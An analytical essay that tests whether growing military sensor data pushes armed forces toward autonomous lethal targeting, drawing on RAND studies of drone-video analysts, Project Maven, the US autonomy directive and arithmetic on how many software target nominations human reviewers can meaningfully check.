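# Whether sensor data volumes push military systems toward autonomous lethal decisions

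## The argument and the terms needed to test it

A familiar argument in defence writing holds that military drones, satellites, radars, microphones and radio receivers collect more data than people can examine, and that the surplus pushes armed forces to let machines choose targets. In this account, software first recommends what to attack and eventually attacks without human approval. Supporters of military AI use the argument to justify buying software, while opponents use it as a warning. Both tend to assume that the volume of data leads to this outcome more or less by itself, and this assumption is the part of the argument that most needs testing.

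### How proponents and critics put it

In *The Input-Output Problem*, two US Army officers, Zelaya and Keeley (2020), made an early case that the US military overloads itself with data. In their account, inputs such as full-motion video keep growing, while the staffs who produce the intelligence estimates and target lists that commanders need still work at human speed. A staff can process everything and miss the deadline for requesting a strike, or it can skim and accept more errors. Their remedy is "autonomy at rest", software that analyses data and helps draft plans, and they expect more from it than from armed robots. They want machine help with target lists but do not argue for weapons that fire on their own.

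Their evidence is narrower than their thesis. For data growth, they cite a RAND projection of more than 40 billion terabytes by 2020, which covers the whole "digital universe" rather than military sensors specifically. Their worked example is about paperwork, which could pile up even at a headquarters with no drones. A battalion's request for an air strike goes up through at least six tiers of command within a 96-hour planning cycle. Since each tier commands three to five units, hundreds or thousands of requests could be in motion at once.

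The critical version of the argument appeared in an essay on the blog Duck of Minerva about the "kill web", a US military concept for linking many sensors and weapons in one network. The essayist expects more sensors and fewer people in the field to lead to a "tipping point" past which nobody sees the whole picture. Algorithms would then package the information and pick the targets, and the human would become a "waypoint" between sensor and weapon. The essay explains the complete removal of the human separately. If an enemy jams communications, the weapon can't receive approval to fire, so commanders have a reason to authorize it in advance. On this account, overload leaves a person approving what an algorithm picked, while lost communications lead to autonomous weapons, a distinction that people who cite the argument often miss.

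*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the argument that human operators "cannot process the data volume or decision tempo the unmanned future will demand." But it gives different reasons for moving people back from the fight, and eventually from approving attacks to supervising them. It says that soldiers are expensive and vulnerable, and that a strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people. These reasons concern casualties and labour, so they would hold even if sensors delivered half as much data.

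### Four claims

The argument is easier to test in pieces. It contains four claims, and each could be true or false:

- Sensors deliver more than people can examine. This would be false, or at least harmless, if staffs kept up with the part that matters and the rest were empty road and sea.
- Militaries respond with software that filters the material and recommends targets. They could also hire analysts, collect less, or leave most of the material unwatched.
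- Human review of those recommendations becomes too short or too deferential to change outcomes. This would be false if reviewers caught a useful share of the bad ones.
- Militaries finally remove the approval. A command might keep it indefinitely, because the law seems to require it, because reviewers do catch errors, or because somebody has to answer for the attack.

Evidence for one claim does not carry over to the next. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain only about a 40% chance. Human approval can also disappear without the earlier steps, as it does in the jamming case.

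### Three pressures

Writers on the subject also run together three different kinds of strain on the people involved.

Data volume is the amount of raw data that sensors deliver, measured in hours of video, images, bytes or separate feeds. According to CSIS, Ukraine's battlefield software Delta takes in data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites and acoustic detectors, along with electronic-warfare feeds, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through chatbots.

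Decision tempo is the number of targets a command tries to decide on per hour or per day. Suppose a general orders a headquarters to go from approving 20 strikes a day to approving 200. If the feeds and staff stay the same, each target gets a tenth of the attention.

Time to impact is the time left before an incoming weapon arrives. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 15 kilometres away, and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, the crew has 50 seconds. Automatic air defences such as Phalanx, which Britain operates, are designed for cases like this. They react to incoming threats faster than a human operator can, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022).

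Evidence about one of these is of little use in judging the others, because they have different causes and remedies. A navy that lets a gun fire automatically at an incoming missile has only seconds to act but very little data to process, perhaps a single radar track with a position and a speed. Its decision therefore does not show what an intelligence staff will do about a backlog of drone footage, which can wait indefinitely. Nor does a backlog show that the staff must make targeting decisions in haste, since a staff that finds only a few targets in the footage may have all day to study each one. Tempo differs from both because a commander can lower it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on military decision software, and its observations on the report describe slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a recognised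 way to reduce civilian casualties.

The pressures can still reinforce one another. Software that clears a data backlog will find more candidate targets, and if a commander wants all of them struck, the larger data volume leads to a faster decision tempo. The argument usually omits that this depends on someone wanting more strikes. In October 2026 Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that AI was crowding out human decision-making and letting forces engage an unprecedented number of targets each day, as dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* reported. His warning is about tempo and would apply even if sensor output had stopped growing.

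### One target, step by step

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from detecting an object to attacking it and assessing the result. To show where machines enter such a sequence, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting), each of which a designer can automate to a different degree.

Imagine a truck that carries a rocket launcher and parks under trees beside a farmhouse.

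A drone acquires information when it passes overhead and the launcher crosses the edge of its picture for nine seconds. Software can steer the camera and choose which frames to send back over a low-bandwidth radio link. This already gives the software influence, because nobody will review a frame it discards.

Next, an analyst or software has to identify the shape. Either can compare it with known vehicles and look for matching radio signals, and software can attach a label and a confidence score. The US Project Maven began with this kind of work on drone footage.

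Selecting a decision is harder to describe because it combines several judgements: whether the launcher is worth attacking today, whether anyone is in the farmhouse, and which weapon would destroy the launcher but leave the house standing. Software can nominate the launcher, rank it above other targets, estimate the damage and propose the weapon. The ICRC illustrates the move from analysis to decision with two outputs. One classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. The other gives 85% confidence that it is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. A person may still have to approve that recommendation, but only after the software has assembled the whole case for it.

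A missile's own seeker then guides it to the launcher. Militaries automated this part of acting long ago. Afterwards the drone films the wreck, and the chain returns to acquiring and analysing.

A machine could therefore do nearly all of the work on the launcher while a person still gave the approval. On the ten-level scale of automation that Parasuraman and his colleagues used, a level-five computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and a level-six computer gives the human a limited time to veto it. Moving from level five to level six means that the system acts when the reviewer doesn't respond, where previously it would have done nothing.

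### Approval, supervision and autonomy

Human approval, often called "human in the loop", means that no attack happens until a person says yes. Under human supervision, or "human on the loop", the machine attacks unless a person stops it. The best-known official definitions come from a US directive that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023.

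The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further operator action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It remains semi-autonomous even if software finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, prioritises the selected ones and times the shot, as long as the operator still selects the targets.

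Under the directive, an officer who picks out the launcher and fires a homing missile at it is using a semi-autonomous weapon. An officer who sends a munition to search the valley for any launcher of that model is using an autonomous one, because a type of vehicle does not count as a "specific target group". If the officer watches the search and can call it off, the weapon is still autonomous but is classed as "operator-supervised".

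The directive does not ban any of this. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase its glossary does not define, and it requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. One exemption from that senior review covers supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they fire at objects and not at people. This exemption allows for the short time before impact, and no exemption mentions a surplus of data. But semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. A military that uses software to recommend targets from surplus data therefore needs no senior review under this directive if an operator selects each target, no matter how fast the operator works.

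People disagree about nearly every part of these definitions. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argued in War on the Rocks in 2025 that US policy contains no such requirement. He wanted to drop the term "loop" because it suggests a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. The text supports Horowitz, because the directive sets out how to approve weapons that engage targets without further intervention and so cannot also require a person to approve each attack. In another War on the Rocks essay, a writer whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalls that many people inside the department believed the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups outside seemed to think the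 Pentagon was stockpiling them. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new definition drops "human" before "operator", but this change matters less than it might appear because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

A larger dispute concerns what counts as the weapon. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that assigns targets and directs a force, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. That would close a gap, though perhaps not the one that matters most for the data argument. Software that recommends a thousand targets to an officer who approves them all would also fall outside the proposed wording, because it still does not engage anything without human intervention. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology explains that the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory reserves "autonomous" for systems that use AI to determine their own course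 of action. A gun that follows preset rules would probably count as automated under that usage, although the American definition of an autonomous weapon would include it.

Even "select" is ambiguous, because who selected a target can depend on what counts as the target. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that human operators directed the drone towards the station and that software on board appears to have picked out the propane tanks. If the target was the station, people selected it and the software only guided the drone in, but if the target was the tanks, the software selected them and the weapon was autonomous. The reported facts do not involve large volumes of data.

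The directive's wording may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a gap that the Pentagon's push for AI in weapons has exposed. States at the UN weapons talks reportedly agreed on basic elements of an international definition that same month, but "in", "on" and "out of" the loop still have no agreed legal force.

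### When a review can change the outcome

These definitions don't establish whether an officer's approval is a meaningful check. An officer who clicks "yes" after five seconds, having seen only the software's own summary, has still formally approved the attack. For the review to matter, the officer needs enough time, some independent view of the evidence, and the practical freedom to refuse. The ICRC is especially worried about the loss of that independent view. When one system merges several analyses that different people used to perform, the officer can no longer question each analysis separately and can only decide whether to trust the system. Even a conscientious officer with plenty of time could therefore fail to review the attack properly.

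Automation bias is the habit of relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine missed. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting an algorithm's advice when it is correct or better than one's own judgement. Soldiers may be prone to either error. In a 2020 survey of Australian military personnel cited by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, 30% were unwilling to deploy alongside potentially lethal robots that decide how to use force without direct human oversight. Survey attitudes are weak evidence of what the same people would do at a screen.

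Both errors make the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change, hard to interpret. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer who rejects those 10 has the same 10% override rate as a reviewer who rejects 10 at random. On average, the second reviewer catches one of the wrong recommendations and rejects nine correct ones.

### What each kind of evidence can show

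Records of data and staffing can show that a backlog exists, but not that anyone changed how they choose targets because of it. Capacity calculations give the maximum number of target nominations a staff could examine at a given review time, but not how well it would examine them. Experiments come closest to showing cause and effect, since the researchers know which advice was wrong, but the participants are often not soldiers and no lives are at stake. Military exercises use real staffs and equipment, but the scenarios are invented, often by people trying to prove that a product works. The history of air defence includes real cases of militaries giving up human approval, but they did so when decisions had to be made in seconds, a pressure intelligence analysts seldom face. Accounts of wartime targeting describe decisions with real stakes, but depend heavily on anonymous insiders and on officials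 defending their own conduct. Official documents, including the 2026 US targeting doctrine, record the reasons militaries are willing to state, which may not be their actual reasons.

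## Records of data collected and analysts available

Most of the publicly available figures behind the data argument are American and more than five years old, and many come from officers who were asking for money at the time. The figures give some support to the first claim, that sensors deliver more data than people can examine. But they mostly describe analysts who watch video or search databases, and seldom the officers who decide what to attack.

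### Drone video and its crews

In 2008 the Intelligence Science Board, a panel of government advisers, warned that analysts had far more images and intercepted signals than they could handle, and that nobody ever looked at much of the material. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, quoted this warning in *Data Flood* (2014), a report for the Navy. The quoted passage gives no figure for the backlog.

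In March 2009, the New York Times reported that drones were collecting more than 10,000 hours of video a month in Iraq and Afghanistan, a figure RAND repeated in *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012). About 14 cameras running day and night would record that much.

RAND also reported staffing figures. The Air Force organised its Predator and Reaper drones into patrols, each of which kept one camera over an area around the clock. A patrol could need up to 192 people, including 30 to analyse video and 23 to analyse intercepted signals. These maximums come from the Air Force's own planning and allow for shifts, leave and illness. The Air Force estimated that about 4,750 people processed and analysed drone intelligence in fiscal year 2011.

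At that point, Air Force analysts had to watch every feed as it arrived, and RAND reported that they could. Each screen had its own watcher. RAND supported this rule because, in old tests with prison cameras, people watching several screens missed about one in six suspicious incidents. The flood of data that officers were warning about had not yet happened for this kind of video.

### Wide-area cameras

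The forecast rested on a new generation of cameras. An ordinary drone camera shows tens or hundreds of square metres at 30 frames a second, a view crews compare to looking through a soda straw. Gorgon Stare, which the Air Force first fielded on Reaper drones in 2011, covered several square kilometres at two frames a second. ARGUS-IS, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, combined the images from 368 five-megapixel cameras into a single image of about 1.8 billion pixels. It could cover about 100 square kilometres, and the Air Force built it into the second version of Gorgon Stare.

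Estimates of the ARGUS frame rate ranged from five to 15 frames a second. At ten, it would record 18 billion pixels a second, about 2,000 times as many as a standard-definition video camera. The whole picture was too big for a screen and, at full resolution, for the communications links, so nobody planned to look at all of it. The system would instead cut out and send smaller windows, each showing roughly what an ordinary drone camera would. RAND credited Gorgon Stare with at least ten windows and ARGUS with up to 65, so analysts would receive at most as much video from one ARGUS camera as from 65 ordinary ones.

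Figures in bytes exaggerate the work in the same way. Lieutenant General Larry James, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, told a conference that Gorgon Stare and a second system, Blue Devil, generated 53 terabytes a day, or "12 years of video". He put the output of all the service's high-definition video systems at six petabytes, or 80 years of video, a day, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Taken literally, 80 years of video a day would require about 29,000 cameras filming around the clock. RAND had counted fewer than 60 ordinary drone feeds at around the same time. James had presumably converted bytes into hours, which gives some idea of the storage required but very little of how many people need to watch screens. In the same speech he said the Air Force would need heavy investment in processing and many more skilled analysts.

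### From camera-hours to analysts

A drone camera that films all day produces 24 hours of video, so each seat in the crew that analyzes it must be filled for three eight-hour shifts. The official crew had seven seats, which makes 21 shifts a day, or 7,665 a year. At RAND's figure of 30 video analysts per patrol, each would work about 255 shifts a year, which is somewhat high for people who also take leave, but still plausible.

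The larger ground stations had three or four people per feed, only one of whom had to keep watching the screen. The others supervised or talked to the pilots and the troops on the ground. The table applies 255 shifts a year to each staffing arrangement. Its last column uses 3,900 feeds, about the number the Air Force expected to have by 2015, counting each window from a wide-area camera as a feed.

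| People on duty per feed | Shifts a day | Analysts employed per feed | Analysts for 3,900 feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (official crew) | 21 | 30 | 117,000 |
| 3.5 (typical crew) | 10.5 | 15 | 58,500 |
| 1 (the watcher alone) | 3 | 4.3 | about 16,700 |

RAND calculated the 117,000 in the top row, equal to about a third of the active-duty Air Force, in order to reject it, and called it a fictitious "scare number". Its researchers doubted that a window cut from a wide-area image needed the same crew as a drone supporting troops. The 3,900 feeds are also doubtful because they correspond to 60 patrols that each carry an ARGUS camera, whereas an early delivery plan for Gorgon Stare had the Air Force receiving three systems by 2014.

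The growth projection behind the number came from Lieutenant General David Deptula, an earlier Air Force intelligence chief, who had warned in 2010 that the service would soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". RAND turned his projection into charts, and Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) reprinted them beside his warning. James told another conference that, according to a RAND study, the Air Force would need more than 100,000 analysts by 2016. Since it obviously could not have them, he said, "We have to let the machine do all that." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It* reported the remark without RAND's reservations. James appears to have meant the number RAND had called fictitious. If so, the Air Force was citing a figure as an outside finding when it depended on the service's own projection and its own most generous crew size.

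### The Navy's data and the analysts it did not reach

RAND's work for the Navy is stronger evidence because it measured demand in tasks with deadlines instead of hours of footage. The researchers modeled analyst productivity using a year of operational data, then calculated how often an imagery analyst would finish analyzing an image in time for the commander who wanted it as the Navy flew more of its large Triton patrol drones. They concluded that the Navy could reach a "tipping point" as early as 2016, after which its analysts could not complete a minimum number of tasks on time.

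That prediction assumed the Navy bought its sensors as planned and changed nothing about how it handled the data. RAND published only a simplified version of the curves, so an outsider can't tell how large the shortfall would have been. RAND was also advising a customer that was choosing a new intelligence system, and the case for the system depended on there being a problem to solve. This is a reason to treat 2016 as a warning rather than a measured event, though it doesn't make the model wrong.

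According to the Navy report, as little as 5% of the data that Navy platforms collected reached the analysts who needed it. For analysts aboard ships, RAND blamed slow connections for a large part of the problem. An analyst could download a terabyte in four minutes on the fastest line ashore, but the same download took about three days over a ship's satellite channel. A Triton could collect ten to 20 terabytes on one mission, so a ship would need weeks to receive it all. Extra analysts or clever software on the ship would not have helped. Sending less data would help, but someone or something would have to choose what to send before the data leaves the aircraft.

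Analysts who had the data commonly said they spent 80% of their time looking for the right data and 20% looking at it, and RAND's simulations supported that split. In an eight-hour shift, this leaves 96 minutes for examining data. Much of the searching was due to how the Navy stored its data. Large files often had no labels, so an analyst had to download several to find the right one. A Secret item might be in a database that people could reach only through a Top Secret network. If better filing had cut searching time by a quarter, the time left for examining data would have doubled without more analysts or ship-recognition software.

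### Remedies that leave the watching to people

RAND recommended that the Navy share intelligence work more widely among its analysts. The Navy gave most tasks to whichever analysts were nearby, even when others elsewhere were free. In RAND's model, sharing the work across a region improved performance, and sharing it worldwide improved it further. RAND also proposed switching sensors on only when there was something to look at, which would reduce the amount of data reaching analysts. It said better sharing would only delay the problem, because analysts fell behind under every arrangement once enough drones were in the air. For the long term, it preferred that the Navy join the intelligence agencies' shared computing cloud and automate some of its workflow.

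For the Air Force, RAND looked at reality television, where a crew may handle 12 to 16 cameras around the clock for weeks. The editors don't rewatch most of the footage and instead rely on notes the crew typed during filming. RAND suggested a similar searchable archive and proposed assigning analysts to an area instead of tying a fixed crew to each aircraft. In a hypothetical day of operations around Baghdad, the area's crew grows from five people to ten by noon, reaches about 14 while analysts help hunt for a mortar team, and then shrinks back to five. Between peaks, the extra analysts return to a pool and do less urgent work.

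The proposal also included triage, in which a supervisor decides which video someone must watch live and which someone can review later, mostly in fast-forward. This is probably the most important of RAND's remedies, because an hour of video no longer has to mean an hour of work. But if a supervisor sets aside a feed that shows an ambush forming, the later review will come too late to warn the patrol.

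RAND still expected object-recognition software to take over much of the routine watching, but judged in 2012 that it was not ready. In a follow-up on these tools, *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013) recommended using them to direct analysts to the frames that mattered. They also recommended standard tests with verified data.

The Navy had asked for more people to handle its sensor data, but budget pressure made it look elsewhere, as RAND's Isaac Porche explained in Route Fifty's *Navy must deal with rising tide of sensor data* (2014). So the Navy turned to software partly because of the volume of data and partly because it could not afford to hire enough people.

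### What Project Maven was for

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work signed the memo that created Project Maven on 26 April 2017. He first asked its team to supply software that would detect and classify objects in drone video and alert the analysts working on it. The team would then add new technology to existing programmes in 90-day "sprints", according to Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017). Work's general idea was for machines to sort data and present patterns to a person, who would decide.

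The project's early goals matched that description. The Department of Defense reported that Maven would focus on 38 classes of objects, chosen especially for the fight against the Islamic State, and would help a workforce that faced millions of hours of video. Military Embedded Systems (2017) reported that Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project day to day, hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Meeting this productivity goal would not have solved the Air Force's staffing problem, because tripling each analyst's output would only reduce RAND's alarming figure of 117,000 analysts to 39,000.

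Maven's founders therefore gave data volume as their reason for building software that filters, which is good evidence for half of the second claim in the data argument. Maven's first task did not include recommending targets, which is the other half of that claim. Work also had a motive besides overload, because he had made artificial intelligence the centre of a strategy to regain a technological lead over Russia and China. He would have had that motive even if the analysts had kept up with their video.

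The Pentagon had also considered adding analysts. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Maven, treated adding 1,000 analysts as neither realistic nor feasible. For fiscal year 2020, the Department of Defense requested $221 million for Maven, enough to pay 1,000 analysts $221,000 each for a year. This comparison makes hiring look somewhat more affordable than it was, because analysts must be paid every year, while the department planned to spend only about $45 million on Maven in each of the next four years. Still, it suggests that the two options had costs of the same order and that the Pentagon had a choice.

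### How much of it anyone needed to see

None of these figures show how much of the material mattered. Ten hours of video of an empty road add as much to the total as ten hours of a firefight, and the Air Force had no good way to tell them apart. Lieutenant General Bob Otto, its intelligence chief in 2015, said that the service had judged its drones by flight hours since 2001 and that nobody could tell him whether the effort was doing any good, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Without knowing the value of the footage its analysts watched, the Air Force could hardly know what it lost when footage went unwatched.

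Some footage is also worth keeping even if nobody watches it at the time. In RAND's Baghdad example, a unit comes under mortar fire and analysts search the recorded Gorgon Stare images for the launcher's flash. They need only the few minutes around the attack. An archive can also show that nothing happened on a particular road last week, which a commander may want to know. For these purposes, a large surplus of unwatched video is an advantage, and the expense is in storing and searching it.

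This weakens the claim of overload but does not disprove it, because records rarely show the work that analysts have no time to do. *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021) described analysts who were so often busy with routine tasks that they could not do larger strategic studies. A force could have analysts watching every video feed and still be overloaded in this sense.

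*Beyond Targeting* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raises a different objection. It examines two processes that decision support software might speed up: the resupply of ammunition to Army artillery units, and the 72-hour cycle in which planners assign aircraft to missions. In both, the main obstacle was getting hold of the data. Much of it existed only at individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that each unit had designed for itself. CSET wants the military to fix this before trying to spread the software more widely.

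These cases don't refute the claim about sensors, since neither involves looking at imagery. But air tasking is close to targeting, and an air tasking planner may have too little usable data while a video analyst nearby has too much. The finding also fits Zelaya and Keeley's example of air strike requests piling up in the chain of command.

CSET is not sceptical of the software. It reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps, a large Army headquarters, used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work with 20 people, where the same work took 2,000 in 2003. The system grew out of Project Maven and combined 179 data sources by 2024. If the comparison is fair, much of the old workforce moved information between people and systems, which has to be done whether or not sensors collect more data than analysts can handle.

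### Who is overloaded, and at which step

The first claim holds best for intelligence analysts in the decade before Maven. They had more still images and intercepts than they could examine, and analysts at sea could not receive most of what the Navy's aircraft collected. The Air Force's video crews were keeping up in 2012 and would have fallen behind only if the new cameras had arrived in large numbers and each window had needed someone to watch it live. Collection has very probably grown a great deal since then, but so has the ability of software to sort it, so the old figures are a poor guide to the backlog in 2026. The kill chain was congested where people sent, found and analysed material, before anyone selected a target. The surplus reaches an officer who approves attacks only after analysts or software have turned it into target nominations, and the officer's workload depends on how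 many nominations they pass on.

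## How many recommendations people can review

Whether officers can keep up with nominations from analysts and software depends partly on simple arithmetic. That arithmetic leaves a command with more choices than people usually acknowledge when they argue that data volumes push militaries toward autonomous lethal decisions.

### The capacity condition

A staff can keep up only if the number of nominations, multiplied by the time needed to review one, does not exceed the reviewer time available. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on institutions that must check AI-generated documents, writes the condition as

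V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the total reviewer time available in that period. L depends on how careful the institution wants its reviewers to be, so nobody can say whether a staff is overloaded until someone sets that standard.

The XVIII Airborne Corps, which did its targeting work with 20 people, adopted a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour in its exercises. One person making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people divided them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If a careful review took ten minutes, the corps would need 167 reviewers to finish within the hour. Ten minutes is only an illustration, since a rocket launcher alone in a field might take one minute to review and a house with a family inside might take a day.

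These figures assume that reviewers never pause. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, each reviewer works 42 minutes an hour. The 20 reviewers then have about 50 seconds per nomination, and the ten-minute review requires 239 people.

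The condition also uses averages, while nominations may arrive in bursts. A staff of 20 can complete 120 ten-minute reviews an hour, twice what is needed for an average of 60 nominations an hour. But if all 60 arrive together after a satellite pass, the last 20 wait 20 minutes before anyone opens them, and by then a mobile launcher may have driven away.

Extra reviewers help only with work that can be divided among them. If 20 analysts and lawyers check the nominations but a single officer must sign them all, that officer still has 3.6 seconds for each one. The command could appoint more approving officers, but each would then know less about what the others had approved nearby.

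### Ways to restore the balance

If the staff of 20 receives 1,000 nominations an hour and wants to spend ten minutes on each, it can review 120 an hour. The table shows what each remedy would require if the staff relied on it alone.

| Remedy | What changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | 167 people instead of 20 | Pay and training for 147 more people |
| A stricter filter | Software passes on 120 nominations an hour | Some real targets never reach a reviewer |
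| Fewer targets | The commander asks for 120 decisions an hour | The command attacks fewer targets, or attacks them later |
| Shorter review | 72 seconds per nomination | Reviewers probably catch fewer errors |
| No review | The software's nominations go straight to attack | Nobody catches errors before the attack |

A command can also combine these measures. With 40 reviewers and five-minute reviews, it could handle 480 nominations an hour, and a filter that removed a little over half of the nominations would leave few enough for them to review.

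When a human must approve each attack, the staff does not have to choose a remedy for the overload. If it does nothing, 880 nominations an hour go unreviewed and nobody attacks them. This protects anyone the software has mistaken for a target, but it may endanger troops within range of a launcher that stays on the list. Overload forces the commander to judge whether those 880 missed opportunities are worse than the errors that a shorter review, or none, would let through. The commander shortens or drops review only after deciding that they are.

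Naito is more pessimistic about hiring. If the work grows by a constant percentage each year and review capacity grows only by a constant amount, the work must eventually exceed capacity. At 30% growth, doubling a fixed staff postpones that point by only 2.6 years. This applies to institutions that anyone can send documents to, such as patent offices and courts. Naito excludes a hospital whose doctors check AI diagnoses, because the hospital controls how many cases it takes. A command that sets the threshold of its own targeting software is more like the hospital. An enemy can add some work by putting out decoys, but the command still decides how many suspicious objects its officers have to review.

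### What filtering does to the list

Using a detector to filter sensor data creates review work, because people must check the objects it flags. Suppose sensors record 1,000,000 objects, of which 1,000 are real targets. A detector that finds 90% of the real targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else will flag 900 real targets and 9,990 other objects. Reviewers then have 10,890 objects to check, of which 8.3% are real targets.

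The detector has removed almost 99% of the objects that people would otherwise have had to search through, but reviewing the remaining nominations at ten minutes each still takes 1,815 hours. Reviewers now have to identify the one in twelve nominations that is a real target, rather than search for suspicious objects.

Collecting more data can make the list worse. If the command adds sensors that record another million objects, none of them targets, the same detector adds 10,000 false alarms, and only 4.3% of its nominations are then real targets. This is the most direct way that data volume overloads reviewers, and it can happen even if the enemy has no more launchers than before. Destroying targets has a similar effect. Once the command has destroyed half of the original 1,000 targets, the detector finds 450 real ones among the original objects and still raises 9,990 false alarms, so the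 share of real targets again falls to 4.3%.

The command could tighten the filter. If a stricter setting cut false alarms to 0.1% but found only 70% of the real targets, the list would shrink to 1,699 nominations, about 41% of them real, and reviewing it would take 283 hours. The detector would also miss 300 real targets instead of 100. A command might accept the 200 additional misses if the targets were supply trucks but refuse if they were missiles that could reach a city.

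Real systems usually combine several kinds of evidence before nominating a target, so their false-alarm rates could be far lower than these invented ones. But the example shows how much a good review helps when real targets are rare. If reviewers approve 95% of the real targets on the first list and mistakenly approve 5% of the false ones, they approve 855 real targets and about 500 false ones. More than a third of the approved attacks would still be aimed at false targets, but without any review the command would attack all 9,990 of them. The improvement depends on reviewers having evidence that the detector lacked.

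### What shorter review does to quality

This arithmetic does not show how many more errors reviewers would miss in 72 seconds than in ten minutes. Some of the best evidence on shorter review comes from patents. The legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied US patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after certain promotions. According to Naito's summary, examiners then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average. This decline suggests that the examiners' greater experience did not fully make up for the lost hours.

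The result applies only partly to targeting. Examiners still had hours after their time was reduced, so the result doesn't measure the effect of cutting a ten-minute review to about a minute. A promoted examiner is also more senior, and perhaps more confident, which could affect decisions regardless of the time allowed.

Hurried officers may not err in the same direction as hurried patent examiners either. US law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the examiner can show a reason to refuse it, so an unfinished search favours the applicant. When a human must approve an attack, an unfinished review formally means no attack, and a hurried officer could reject everything that looked doubtful. In practice, much depends on which decisions the officer has to explain. If superiors question every refusal and few approvals, the officer is in much the same position as the examiner and haste should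 produce more attacks, but haste might produce more refusals if an investigation follows every mistaken strike. Busy people may also defer more to a machine's advice, a possibility that experimenters have tested directly.

The patent evidence therefore gives good reason to expect that trained professionals do worse work when an institution cuts their time, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much worse a targeting officer would do.

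### Reading an override rate

A command can look for hasty review in its officers' override rate, but a very low rate proves very little unless somebody knows roughly how often the software is wrong. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers override only ten, at least 90 wrong nominations pass, and the review is failing. If only ten are wrong, the same ten overrides could mean that reviewers caught every mistake.

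A higher rate is harder to interpret. Two groups of reviewers could each override 105 of the 1,000 nominations and do very different work:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations overridden | 60 | 15 |
| Correct nominations overridden | 45 | 90 |
| Total overrides | 105 | 105 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 40 | 85 |

Someone who chose 105 nominations at random would catch 10 or 11 of the wrong ones on average, so the second group does only slightly better than chance. Some overrides may also be unrelated to the software's accuracy, such as when an officer rejects a correctly identified launcher because no aircraft is available or because the strike would kill too many civilians.

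The number of errors caught can mislead in the same way. Naito points out that an institution observes only the errors its reviewers detect. Suppose the first group's workload triples to 3,000 nominations, 300 of them wrong, and the extra work reduces the share of errors it catches from 60% to 20%. The group still catches 60 errors, so its commander sees the same number as before, but the number of wrong nominations that pass has risen from 40 to 240.

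To find out how good the review is, a command needs some nominations that it knows to be right or wrong. In an exercise, the organisers can include wrong nominations on purpose. In a war, a second team could re-examine a random sample with no deadline, though it might have no better evidence than the first team.

### Watching for rare mistakes

Giving people more time does not solve every problem with review. A person supervising a system may have nothing to do for an hour and then have to notice a single bad choice in time to stop it.

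Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch for rare signals during two-hour sessions. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more gradually. Later researchers confirmed this "vigilance decrement" in many other tasks. Typically, at least half of the decline came in the first 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35. In one test, 52 people watched a mock-up of a highly automated air traffic control display for two hours. The display always showed 16 targets, and ten times in each half hour its characters changed in a way the watchers had to report. They took longer to notice the changes as the session went on.

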